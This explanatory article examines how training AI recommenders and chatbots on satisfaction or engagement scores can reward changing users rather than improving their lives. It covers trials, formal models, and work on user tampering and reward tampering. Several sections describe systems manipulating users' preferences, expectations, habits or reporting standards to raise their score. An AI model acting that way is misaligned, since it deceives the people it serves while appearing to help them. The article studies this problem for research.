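# Subjective welfare targets and the incentive to change users rather than their lives

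## What is a subjective welfare target, and why use one?

A subjective welfare target is a quantity that a learning system is rewarded for raising and that depends on the user's own attitudes or responses. Examples include satisfaction ratings, thumbs-up clicks, and engagement (observed use such as clicks, watch time or return visits) when a company treats it as a sign of what people want. The score can rise because the user's circumstances have improved, such as her health, income, skills or relationships. It can also rise because she has changed. She may want different things, expect less, have picked up a habit, or now call "good" what she used to call "fair". Training on the score alone rewards both kinds of change without distinguishing between them, and computer scientists, economists and philosophers have all worked on the problem this creates.

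People can rate a chatbot more highly without being better off for using it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial in which researchers asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B so that some participants got a warm partner that behaved as if it sought a relationship and others got a cold, formal one. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after each conversation. The warm versions scored 7.4 points higher than the cold ones on engagement and 5.4 points higher on likeability, but no higher on helpfulness. At the end of the month, standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being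 showed no discernible difference between the groups. A company choosing between these chatbots on engagement ratings would choose a warm one, even though the trial found no sign that warmth left users better off.

Those questionnaires are also self-reports, so the trial did not observe circumstances directly, and it covered only a month of short chats. But the estimate for emotional health was precise (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations), so any benefit the researchers missed was probably small.

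People's behavior can be as misleading about their welfare as what they say. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a problem later reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the control group. Two to three weeks after the conversations, the well-being of those who had discussed a problem was no better than the control group's.

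### Theory, measure and target

Theories of well-being, measures and targets are different things. A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person in itself. A measure is a tool, such as a questionnaire, for finding out how much of that good a person has. A target is the number that developers train a system to raise.

Suppose the managers of a video service believe that people's lives go better when they get what they want. They measure this with a satisfaction survey, but few users answer surveys, so they train their system on watch time. A critic could object to watch time but accept the survey, or object to the survey but still agree with the managers about what makes a life go well. A measure can also be sound until it becomes a target. A statistician who asks people how satisfied they are has little effect on their answers, but training a system on those answers gives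 the system an incentive to change them.

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, and social scientists also rely heavily on life satisfaction. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like while cutting them off from the real world. Hedonists must accept that plugging in would make a user's life go better, and most people recoil from that conclusion.

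Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She has to actually get it; feeling satisfied is not enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, someone who wants to write a great novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one.

Life-satisfaction theories base a person's welfare on her favourable attitude towards her life as a whole. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) suggests that such a theory may amount to a desire theory that counts only "global" desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole.

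Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Her health, for example, is a fact about her body even if she does not care about it.

People with different theories of well-being can use the same target. A satisfaction rating suits a life-satisfaction theorist most directly, but a hedonist can use it as a rough report of pleasure, and an objective-list theorist can use it if satisfied people tend to have friends and good health. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to measure well-being, notes that the theories often agree in practice, since someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. But they can disagree, because researchers match hedonism to measures of momentary mood and the global desire theory to life-satisfaction surveys, and a high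 income raises life satisfaction more than it raises mood.

### How systems learn from feedback

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines recommender systems as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content on social media, streaming services, shops and other sites. Slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe how such a system fills a feed. It gathers thousands of candidate items and estimates the probability that the user will click, like, share, comment on or finish watching each one. It then scores each item by a weighted sum of these estimates and shows the highest-scoring items. People set the system's target by choosing what it predicts and how much weight each prediction gets.

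The estimates come from records of past behaviour, and the feed influences the behaviour recorded next. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure and back to behaviour. Developers mostly grade the results against behaviour too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that the dominant tests, including click-through rate, use what users do as the ground truth for whether they are satisfied. A recommender can therefore pass these tests without anyone asking users whether they are satisfied.

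Some recommenders, and most chatbots, also learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. At each step the system takes an action, such as showing a video or writing a reply, and receives a reward: a number that records how well the action did by the developers' chosen standard. The rule that takes the system from what it has observed to its next action is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that total reward goes up. (Reward here need not be anything like pleasure. It is a score for the training algorithm to work with.)

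The total can cover one step, such as the next click, or many, such as a month of visits. The length of this span is the optimisation horizon. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), training over a long horizon gives a recommender an incentive to manipulate its users' preferences.

Developers first train chatbots to predict text, then train them further on human approval. Commonly, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. Kirk and colleagues observe that the verdicts usually come from single interactions, although people go on using chatbots for months. In their trial, the warm chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging than the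 cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, so ratings from the first session alone would have overstated how much people went on liking them.

### The case for asking the user

Subjective targets are quick and easy to measure. Participants in that trial gave more than 37,000 engagement ratings in a month, one after each chat, while the researchers gave the questionnaires on emotional and social health only at the start and the end. Learning systems need frequent, prompt feedback. Health, income and friendship change slowly and for many reasons, and a company can't see most of the changes.

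A company also can't avoid the question by declining to have a target. Stray and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids bad outcomes without also defining good ones. For example, a ban on false stories doesn't determine which true ones a news recommender should show. Welfare economists faced a similar problem long before recommenders existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which people reveal by what they choose, because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people. Platforms rely on the same assumption, called revealed preference, when they treat a click as evidence of what a user prefers.

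Another argument for a subjective target is moral. Life-satisfaction theories fit a liberal ideal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) calls "individual sovereignty", the idea that each person should decide how well their life is going for them. A target that ignores the user's opinion gives that decision to someone else, quite possibly a company with something to sell her, which is one reason critics call objective lists élitist.

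But it isn't always clear that a recommender should defer to the user. Stray and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a user who asks for dieting videos. The recommender can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her. Stray and colleagues leave open what the recommender should do, but it is hard to see how her request could settle the question.

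### From choice to preference to welfare

The argument from deference assumes that clicks and ratings show what people want, and that getting what they want is good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate. Recommenders are usually said to estimate a user's preferences and then find items that are good for her. This justifies them by their effects on welfare, as measured by preference satisfaction. Khosrowi and Beck call this justification undertheorised and defective. They argue that most of the research contains no explicit theory of which preferences bear on welfare, only vague appeals to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. If they are right, researchers cannot cite satisfied preferences as proof that recommenders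 make people better off, though it does not follow that recommenders make people worse off.

A thought experiment of Derek Parfit's shows how the step from preference to welfare can fail. Imagine a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without. It costs nothing and the supply never runs out. Someone who starts taking it will have a strong desire satisfied every day for the rest of her life, so on a simple count of satisfied desires she gains. Hardly anyone thinks she does. Desire theorists have responded by counting only some desires, such as those about her life as a whole or those she would have with full information. A click does not reveal which kind of desire lies behind it. (Philosophers raise a related worry about adaptive preferences, which people form by ceasing to want what they cannot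 have.)

People's choices can also fail to reveal their preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that she loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If she had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it might be the right response.

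In the model each user has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" looks ahead, and the model takes its preferences to be the user's real ones. The user works through a stream of items, and four quantities govern what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is what system 2 could get by spending the same time elsewhere.
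- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The authors call this the content's span.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness.

A session then has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. Once it has had enough she would like to stop, but she carries on for as long as system 1 keeps getting hooked. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. So, for a user who visits at all:

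Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 can foresee all this, and if the net value would be negative the user stays away. The platform observes session length and never observes value. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the value. With illustrative figures of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the formulas give:

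| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Just past that point she quits, which matches the familiar case of the heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

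Now suppose the platform improves its content instead, keeping *p* at 0 and raising *q* to 0.95. Sessions again last 20 items, but now they are worth 20 to the user. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases by session length alone. The company in this model already cares only about its users' welfare, so better intentions would not fix the problem.

Maximising engagement also maximises value when all the available improvements are in quality. When moreish items are also more valuable to system 2, engagement and value can rise together for a while before they diverge. They can diverge even when the user has no impulsive self. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video, who gets what she came for from one short, clear video but spends far longer on a string of confusing ones.

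The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and it stipulates that their reflective preferences are the ones that count. It also suggests an obvious repair, which is to ask users for their reflective (system 2) judgments, and Raghavan mentions user surveys as one way for a platform to learn which kind of content it is serving. But a survey works in this setting partly because the user's preferences don't change. She may waste an evening, but the next day she wants just what she wanted before. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they distinguish moreishness from addiction, since formal models of addiction also include how past consumption changes what a person gets from consuming or abstaining later.

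## How can a satisfaction score rise while a life stays the same?

Suppose a video service combines satisfaction ratings and return visits into one score. Over a year, the score rises by a tenth while its users' health, income, skills and friendships stay the same. Five kinds of change could cause the rise, alone or together.

| Route | What changes | Are individual users more satisfied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
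| Changed preferences | What users want | Yes |
| Lowered expectations | What they compare their lives with | Yes, at least for a while |
| Formed habits | What they do without deciding to | Not necessarily, but they use the service more |
| Shifted reporting standards | What they take a "7" to mean | No |
| Changed mix | Who stays, and who answers the survey | No, but the average rises |

The right-hand column matters because theories of well-being can differ on whether a user is better off when she has come to want only what she already has. But she is not better off under any theory if she feels exactly as she did before and now rates that feeling 7 instead of 6.

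### Changed preferences

How satisfied a person is with her life depends partly on how much each part of it matters to her. Suppose a woman rates her sporting life 2 out of 10 and her friendships 8. If the two matter equally to her, her overall satisfaction is 5. If she comes to care four times as much about friends as about sport, it rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8, even though she plays no more sport and has no more friends than before.

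Something like this seems to happen to injured athletes. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Marmura, Getgood and Bryant, 2026) followed 171 patients, with an average age of 24, after surgery to rebuild a torn knee ligament. A year after the operation, 122 of the 158 remaining patients said they had stopped playing a sport since the injury, and 108 of the 158 called the state of their knee satisfactory. At least 72 patients, nearly half, must therefore have given up a sport and still been satisfied with their knee. In a related interview study by the same team, patients said that the place of sport in their lives had changed, and with it what they meant by a good quality of life.

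The counts do not show how much of the satisfaction came from changed priorities. The patients' knees had also healed a good deal, and patients were asked whether they had given up a sport but not why. The pattern recurs in other illnesses. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based and mixed-method health studies, reports patients who rearranged their priorities to compensate for changes in their health. These patients' preferences changed in response to their options, although nobody set out to change what they wanted.

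### Lowered expectations

People often judge what they get by what they expected to get. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, built a model of consumer satisfaction on this idea, which marketing researchers call expectancy disconfirmation. In the model, a customer's satisfaction depends on both what she expected and the gap between that and what she got. This gap is the "disconfirmation", and it is positive when the product is better than expected. Oliver found support for the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination. Favero, Walker and Zhang (2025), in *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction*, replicated an earlier test of the model on local government services.

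In its simplest form the model is a sum. Write *P* for how good the product is, *E* for how good the customer expected it to be, and *a* and *b* for two positive weights:

Satisfaction = *aE* + *b*(*P* − *E*) = *bP* + (*a* − *b*)*E*

The term *aE* is included because high expectations can also raise satisfaction. ESMT Berlin's *When do customers get what they expect?* describes research in which customers look for confirmation of what they already believe, so those who expect good service tend to see it, especially if they aren't paying close attention. Lowering expectations therefore raises satisfaction only if *b* is larger than *a*, which has to be measured and may differ between services.

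*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which 26 people chose 150 times between a certain sum of money and a gamble, and were asked every two or three choices how happy they were. Participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with their winnings. It averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that chance could easily explain.

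Recent surprises explained their mood better than total earnings did. The model that Rutledge and colleagues fitted has this form:

Happiness = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × (certain rewards) + *w*₂ × (expected values of gambles) + *w*₃ × (prediction errors)

A prediction error is what a gamble paid minus what it was worth on average. The terms in brackets are running totals that give older events less weight. For a typical participant, £1 won five rounds ago had 8% of the effect of £1 won just now. All three weights on events were positive, so a promising gamble cheered people up before they knew the result. But *w*₂ was smaller than *w*₃, so for any given payout, a higher expectation added a little happiness in advance and took away more when the result came in. In terms of Oliver's model, *b* was larger than *a*.

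The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT's atlas entry for *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* records a successful preregistered replication from 2021. In a later experiment, reported in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of a prize separately from the chance of winning it. They found that happiness followed surprises about the chance of winning but not about the size of the prize.

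The brain scans in the original experiment weakly suggest that expectations change how people feel, not only how they fill in the scale. When participants saw the result, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, rose with the payout and fell with the expected value, as their happiness ratings did. But a test of whether events affected happiness through this activity found no significant effect. The experiment also measured mood during a gambling game, which is very different from satisfaction with a service or a life.

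Thompson and colleagues (1996), in *Effects of actual waiting time, perceived waiting time, information delivery*, interviewed 1,631 people by telephone two to four weeks after they visited a hospital emergency department. Those who thought they had waited less time than expected were more satisfied overall, but actual waiting time did not predict satisfaction. The researchers concluded that managing patients' perceptions and expectations might do more for satisfaction than shortening the wait. That is close to recommending that hospitals raise satisfaction by changing how patients see the wait, and no learning system was involved. However, the evidence is only a correlation. Patients who liked the staff may have remembered the wait as shorter than they had expected.

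Nguyen and Chang's *Demystifying The Role of Information Provision in Travellers' Satisfaction* reports a randomised trial of 242 tourists from Hanoi who had booked week-long package tours of Singapore in February. The tourists expected much better weather than they got, predicting 76 on a 100-point index of comfort for outdoor activities when the actual figure was 56. Before departure, one group received a description of typical February weather and another received information about Singapore's culture. The tours had a fixed programme that did not depend on the weather, so the weather information could not help anyone plan a better holiday. Those who received it still enjoyed the trip more, by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale.

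That effect is small, and it came from telling people the truth, which most of us would want a tour operator to do. A company could presumably lower expectations with false information too, but the trial doesn't show how well that would work. In at least one survey experiment, changing people's expectations of a public service did not change their satisfaction with it.

### A worked example, with adaptation

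A toy calculation shows why an optimiser might prefer expectations to circumstances. Suppose a user reports her satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 according to this rule:

Report = 5 + circumstances − expectations

Her circumstances are at 6 and her expectations at 7, so she reports 4. Raising her circumstances by one point takes the system 10 units of effort, and lowering her expectations by one point takes 2. The system has 10 units available.

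| How the system spends 10 units | Circumstances | Expectations | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| On circumstances | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| On expectations | 6 | 2 | 9 |

A system that maximises her report will spend everything on expectations, and her life will be no better.

The result depends on how many units each change is assumed to take. If lowering expectations by a point took 20 units, using 10 units that way would produce a report of only 4.5, and the system would do better to improve her circumstances. The rule also allows expectations to fall as far as the budget permits. Nguyen and Chang's forecast must have taken almost no effort to send, but it gained only 0.15 points, and sending it again would presumably have gained less. Lowering expectations may therefore be easy at first and soon become difficult, in which case a system would take the easy gains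 from lowering expectations before it turned to circumstances. Only measurement can settle how easy it is for a real recommender or chatbot to lower expectations.

Now suppose the system does improve her circumstances, from 6 to 7, and she gets used to it. Her expectations rise from 7 to 8 and her report falls back to 4. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, or the "hedonic treadmill". People adjust to lasting changes in their lives, and their happiness drifts back towards its earlier level. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that their model could explain this, because a person who keeps updating her expectations stops being surprised by a change that lasts.

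If her expectations catch up completely after one month, a permanent improvement raises her report for only that month. A friendship that lasts forty years adds the same single point to the system's score as one that ends after a few weeks, though the loss of the short one will later subtract a point. To hold her report at 5, the system would have to make her life better by another point every month. A subjective target can therefore go wrong even when nobody tampers with expectations, because it undercounts lasting improvements.

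Lowered expectations may wear off. If she notices that her circumstances are still at 6, her expectations may climb from 2 back towards 7, and the system will have to push them down again. Lowering them all the way from 7 to 2 would take 10 units each time. That would still raise her score by five points, while the same 10 units spent on improving her circumstances would raise it by one.

Adaptation is often partial. In the knee study, patients' average score for knee-related quality of life was 30 out of 100 before surgery, 60 a year later and 70 after two years. If they had fully adapted to their repaired knees, the score would have come back down.

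### Formed habits

A habit can raise engagement without changing anyone's satisfaction. When a person repeats an action in the same setting, the setting begins to prompt the action, and she no longer has to decide. Someone who opens an app each morning because yesterday's video was good may, some months later, open it because she has sat down with her coffee, and the usage log records a visit in both cases.

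Lally, van Jaarsveld, Potts and Wardle (2010), in *How are habits formed*, timed this process. They asked 96 volunteers to pick something to eat, drink or do once a day in a fixed context, such as after breakfast, and to report daily for 12 weeks on how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose reports fitted this curve well, the median time to come close to the plateau was 66 days, and individual estimates ran from 18 days to 254. A product test that lasts two weeks would miss most of that. The volunteers had chosen behaviours they thought were good for them, so a habit can obviously serve a person's interests. The trouble is that once she has one, her visits say less about whether it does. (Researchers have studied habits on social media in particular.)

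In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user stays away when content is too moreish to be worth a visit, as in the earlier example with moreishness at 0.95. If she visits out of habit instead, the same formulas give a session of 29 items and a net value to her of −9. Measured by engagement, this looks like the platform's best result yet. Kleinberg and colleagues did not model this case, but it follows from their equations if the user no longer weighs up whether to visit.

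### Shifted reporting standards

A student rates her public speaking at 6 out of 10 before taking a course. During the course she hears excellent speakers and improves a good deal. Afterwards she gives herself 6 again, because she has a better idea of what a 10 sounds like. Her reporting standard has risen, so comparing the two ratings hides her progress. If it had fallen, the comparison would have shown progress that never happened.

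*The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces this worry to educational researchers in the 1970s, who called the problem response shift. Health researchers took it up because they track patients' quality of life with questionnaires over months or years. The usual definition, which *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* credits to Sprangers and Schwartz in 1999, covers three changes:

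- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard of measurement, like the student's.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of her life matter to her.
- Reconceptualisation is a change in what she takes the question to be about, such as what "quality of life" means.

Only recalibration is purely a change in reporting. Reprioritisation is a preference shift, and it can leave a person truly more satisfied, as in the example of sport and friendship. A questionnaire score combines all these changes. An engineer can check a thermometer against an instrument of known accuracy, but as *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out, a person who rates her own life has no standard outside herself to check the rating against.

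Researchers have two main ways of trying to detect recalibration. One is the then-test, in which patients fill in a questionnaire once before treatment and twice afterward, first for how they are now and then for how they think they were before. Both later answers should use the same standard, so the difference between them should show the change as the patient now sees it. Researchers estimate recalibration from the gap between the original "before" score and the remembered one.

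Marmura and colleagues used this test on their knee patients. On a scale for symptoms such as stiffness and swelling, where 100 is best, the average patient scored 64.4 before surgery and 81.5 two years after it, an improvement of 17.1 points. But when patients looked back, they rated their knees before surgery at 47.3 on average, which doubles the improvement to 34.2 points. Across all the scales, the average shift between the two ratings of the knee before surgery was 3 to 18 points, and three-quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one scale.

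In most of these shifts, patients became harder to please, so their ordinary scores understated how much they had improved. Only 6% to 27% of patients, depending on the scale and the year, became more lenient by 10 points or more. The study therefore gives no reason to expect standards to drift in a company's favour on their own, but it does suggest that they can change a lot in a year or two without anyone trying to change them.

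The then-test depends on memory, which is a serious weakness. A patient may recall her knee as worse than it was because she has forgotten, or because she assumes that an operation must have helped. The test result combines such errors with any change of standard. Marmura and colleagues accept that no valid method separates the two, and they tried to reduce the effect of memory errors by ignoring shifts smaller than 10 points. In their interview study, they also showed patients their original scores. Patients generally explained that they now saw things differently, rather than conceding that they had misremembered. That is some evidence for a real change of standard, though people are good at finding explanations for their own inconsistencies.

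The other method, anchoring vignettes, does not rely on memory. Respondents read a short description of a fictional person, called a vignette, and rate that person on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Because everyone reads the same description, differences in their ratings should reflect differences in how they use the scale. In *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults*, each respondent rated two fictional people, one healthier than the other. The researchers then replaced each self-rating with its position relative to the respondent's ratings of those two people: below both, equal to the lower, between them, equal to the higher, or above both.

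Most researchers use vignettes to compare different groups of people, but the same logic applies to one person at two times. Suppose a user rates her own social life 5 in January and 7 in June, and gives the same two ratings to the social life of Anna, a fictional character. Anna hasn't changed, so the user's standard probably has. If the user instead rates Anna's social life 5 both times, she has probably become more satisfied with her own.

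This works only under two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge themselves and the fictional person by the same standard. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone takes the description to show the same level of health or happiness. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains how each can fail. Conscientious people may judge their own health more strictly than other people's, and someone who has had a mental illness may read a description of it differently from someone who hasn't.

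The assumptions do fail in practice. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them on people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and found that neither assumption held between countries. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in some places but not others. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* tested vignette equivalence by checking whether 846 Sydney residents put three fictional lives in the expected order. The results look more encouraging, with 86% of responses meeting the test and only 1.4% inconsistent with it, but two people can agree on the order and still disagree about how good each life is.

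Better vignettes may help a little. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried pictures in place of text. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used general descriptions of pain, fatigue and enjoyment of life, on the grounds that people read these more uniformly than descriptions of particular diseases. Checking response consistency is harder. The eight-country study could do it by comparing self-ratings with measurements of how well people moved and thought, but life satisfaction has no equivalent physical test.

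Even a perfect vignette would detect only some of the ways a score can rise while a life stays the same. Suppose a woman has come to expect less of her own life but still expects as much as before for other people. She rates herself higher but rates Anna, the person in the vignette, the same, so the method counts her as more satisfied. That result is correct, but it doesn't show whether her circumstances have improved.

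### A changed mix of people

An average score can rise without anyone changing. Suppose five users rate a service 8 and five rate it 4, for an average of 6. If three of the unhappy users leave, the remaining seven average 6.9, though they all feel the same as before. The average also rises if the three stay but stop answering the survey, or if the company asks for ratings mainly when people are likely to be pleased.

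The knee study shows how much room this leaves, even in careful research with few dropouts. One year after surgery, 108 of 158 patients (68%) called their knee satisfactory. At two years, 117 said yes, 25 said no, and 4 of those taking part left the question blank, so 82% of those who answered were satisfied. It looks like a rise of 14 percentage points. But there were 16 fewer answers than the year before. If all 16 missing answers would have been "no", only 117 of the original 158 were satisfied, which is 74%, and more than half of the apparent rise came from who answered. If all 16 would have been "yes", the figure is 84%. (This assumes that nobody who missed the first follow-up came back for the second.)

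The truth is probably somewhere in between, and nothing suggests that the missing patients were all unhappy. The clinic also kept 85% of its patients for two years. Most companies hear from a far smaller share of their users, and not at all from those who have deleted their accounts.

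## When does a learning system gain an incentive to change its users?

A learning system gains an incentive to change its users' wants, expectations or standards when its actions can affect them and they in turn affect its later reward. In this technical sense, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn more reward, so even a program that contains no representation of users can have an incentive to change them.

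A recommender that learns from a month of clicks meets both conditions. Whether it changes its users also depends on the time horizon used in training, how it learns, and how easily people change.

### Incentives as paths in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which things a system has an incentive to influence. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. Arrows into the square show what the system can observe when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop, so the user's opinions before and after a recommendation need separate circles.

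One of their examples is a system that picks a series of posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

A learning system's incentive to change its users is an example of what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable if it can affect its reward by changing that variable.

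Suppose the system can show a user either political or apolitical posts. Political posts get her worked up, and she clicks on 60% of them when worked up but would click on only 40% if calm. Now imagine that the system shows the same political posts, but she has the opinions and mood she would have had after apolitical ones. The click rate falls from 60% to 40%. Only her state of mind has changed, so part of the system's reward must come from the posts' effect on it.

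The formal definition makes the same comparison. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision *d* for which

*E*[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ *E*[*U*]

Here *U* is the total reward and *E* is its expected value given what the system has observed. On the left-hand side, *X* responds to *d*, while everything else responds to the decision the system actually makes.

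Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on *X* if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the reward. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but the presence of one means only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, and the real numbers may not.

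For a system to have an instrumental control incentive on something, the causal path has to start at the system's decision. A recommender would get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but nothing it shows them can change the opinions they arrived with, so it has no such incentive on those opinions.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Whoever draws the diagram has to know which variables affect which, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the earlier worked example, the system lowered the user's expectations because that took less effort than improving her circumstances. The diagram would look the same if lowering her expectations were ten times harder.

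### From recommendation to interests to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to recommenders that make many decisions in a row. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Besides the system's actions (here, its recommendations) and a reward function (here, 1 for a click), it has three parts:

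- The states are the situations the system can be in. For a recommender, a state is mostly a record of what it has recommended lately and what the user clicked on.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

A record of clicks doesn't fully capture a user's interests. Two students might join a news site and click on the same three articles about student politics, one because he cares about politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for the interests that the record doesn't capture. An arrow runs from these interests to the next click, and another runs from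 each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what interests them.

The system can now reach its reward in two ways:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to use the first path. The second gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests and makes possible what Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering, which they define in two ways.

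User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some point. Such a goal requires the path, and the system must also be able to cause some change in the user's interests that raises its expected reward.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make through the same training process if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

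A system may not learn to tamper even when tampering is learnable. In a simulation, an experimenter can check whether a system meets the second definition by deleting the arrow from recommendations to interests and training the system again, but this can't be done with real users. The definition applies whether or not the change is bad. A music service would count as exploiting user tampering if it started newcomers on easy jazz albums because they would then enjoy harder ones.

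### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already studied systems that interfere with their own reward functions. For example, a household robot might learn from its owner how much she values tidiness compared with quiet. The correct answer doesn't depend on the robot, but the robot earns reward according to its current estimate. If its behaviour can influence that estimate, it can earn more reward by pushing the estimate towards whichever is easier to provide.

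Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that changes its users is not another case of this, even though the user's response determines the reward. The recommender's reward function only assigns a value of 1 to each click, and that value stays the same however much the user changes. Changing the user alters the probability that she clicks on a given article. That probability is part of the transition function, which describes the environment, so they class user tampering as "transition tampering".

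The distinction matters because several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume uninformativity, which means that the hidden quantity the system is supposed to serve has no effect on the states it observes next. For a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests and the states are records of her clicks. Her interests affect what she clicks, so the assumption fails. Designers could satisfy it by removing the clicks from the record, but then the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

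Everitt and colleagues suggest another fix that comes closer to working. They would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user as she originally was. The system would then gain nothing by changing her. The model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

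Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If a user develops an interest in politics for her own reasons, a recommender that relies on the old model will keep showing her very little of it. Designers could update the model from her recent clicks, but those clicks may reflect the recommender's own influence. They would have to separate the changes it caused from her natural preference shift, meaning how her preferences would have changed without it, and doing so is much harder than redrawing a diagram.

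### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

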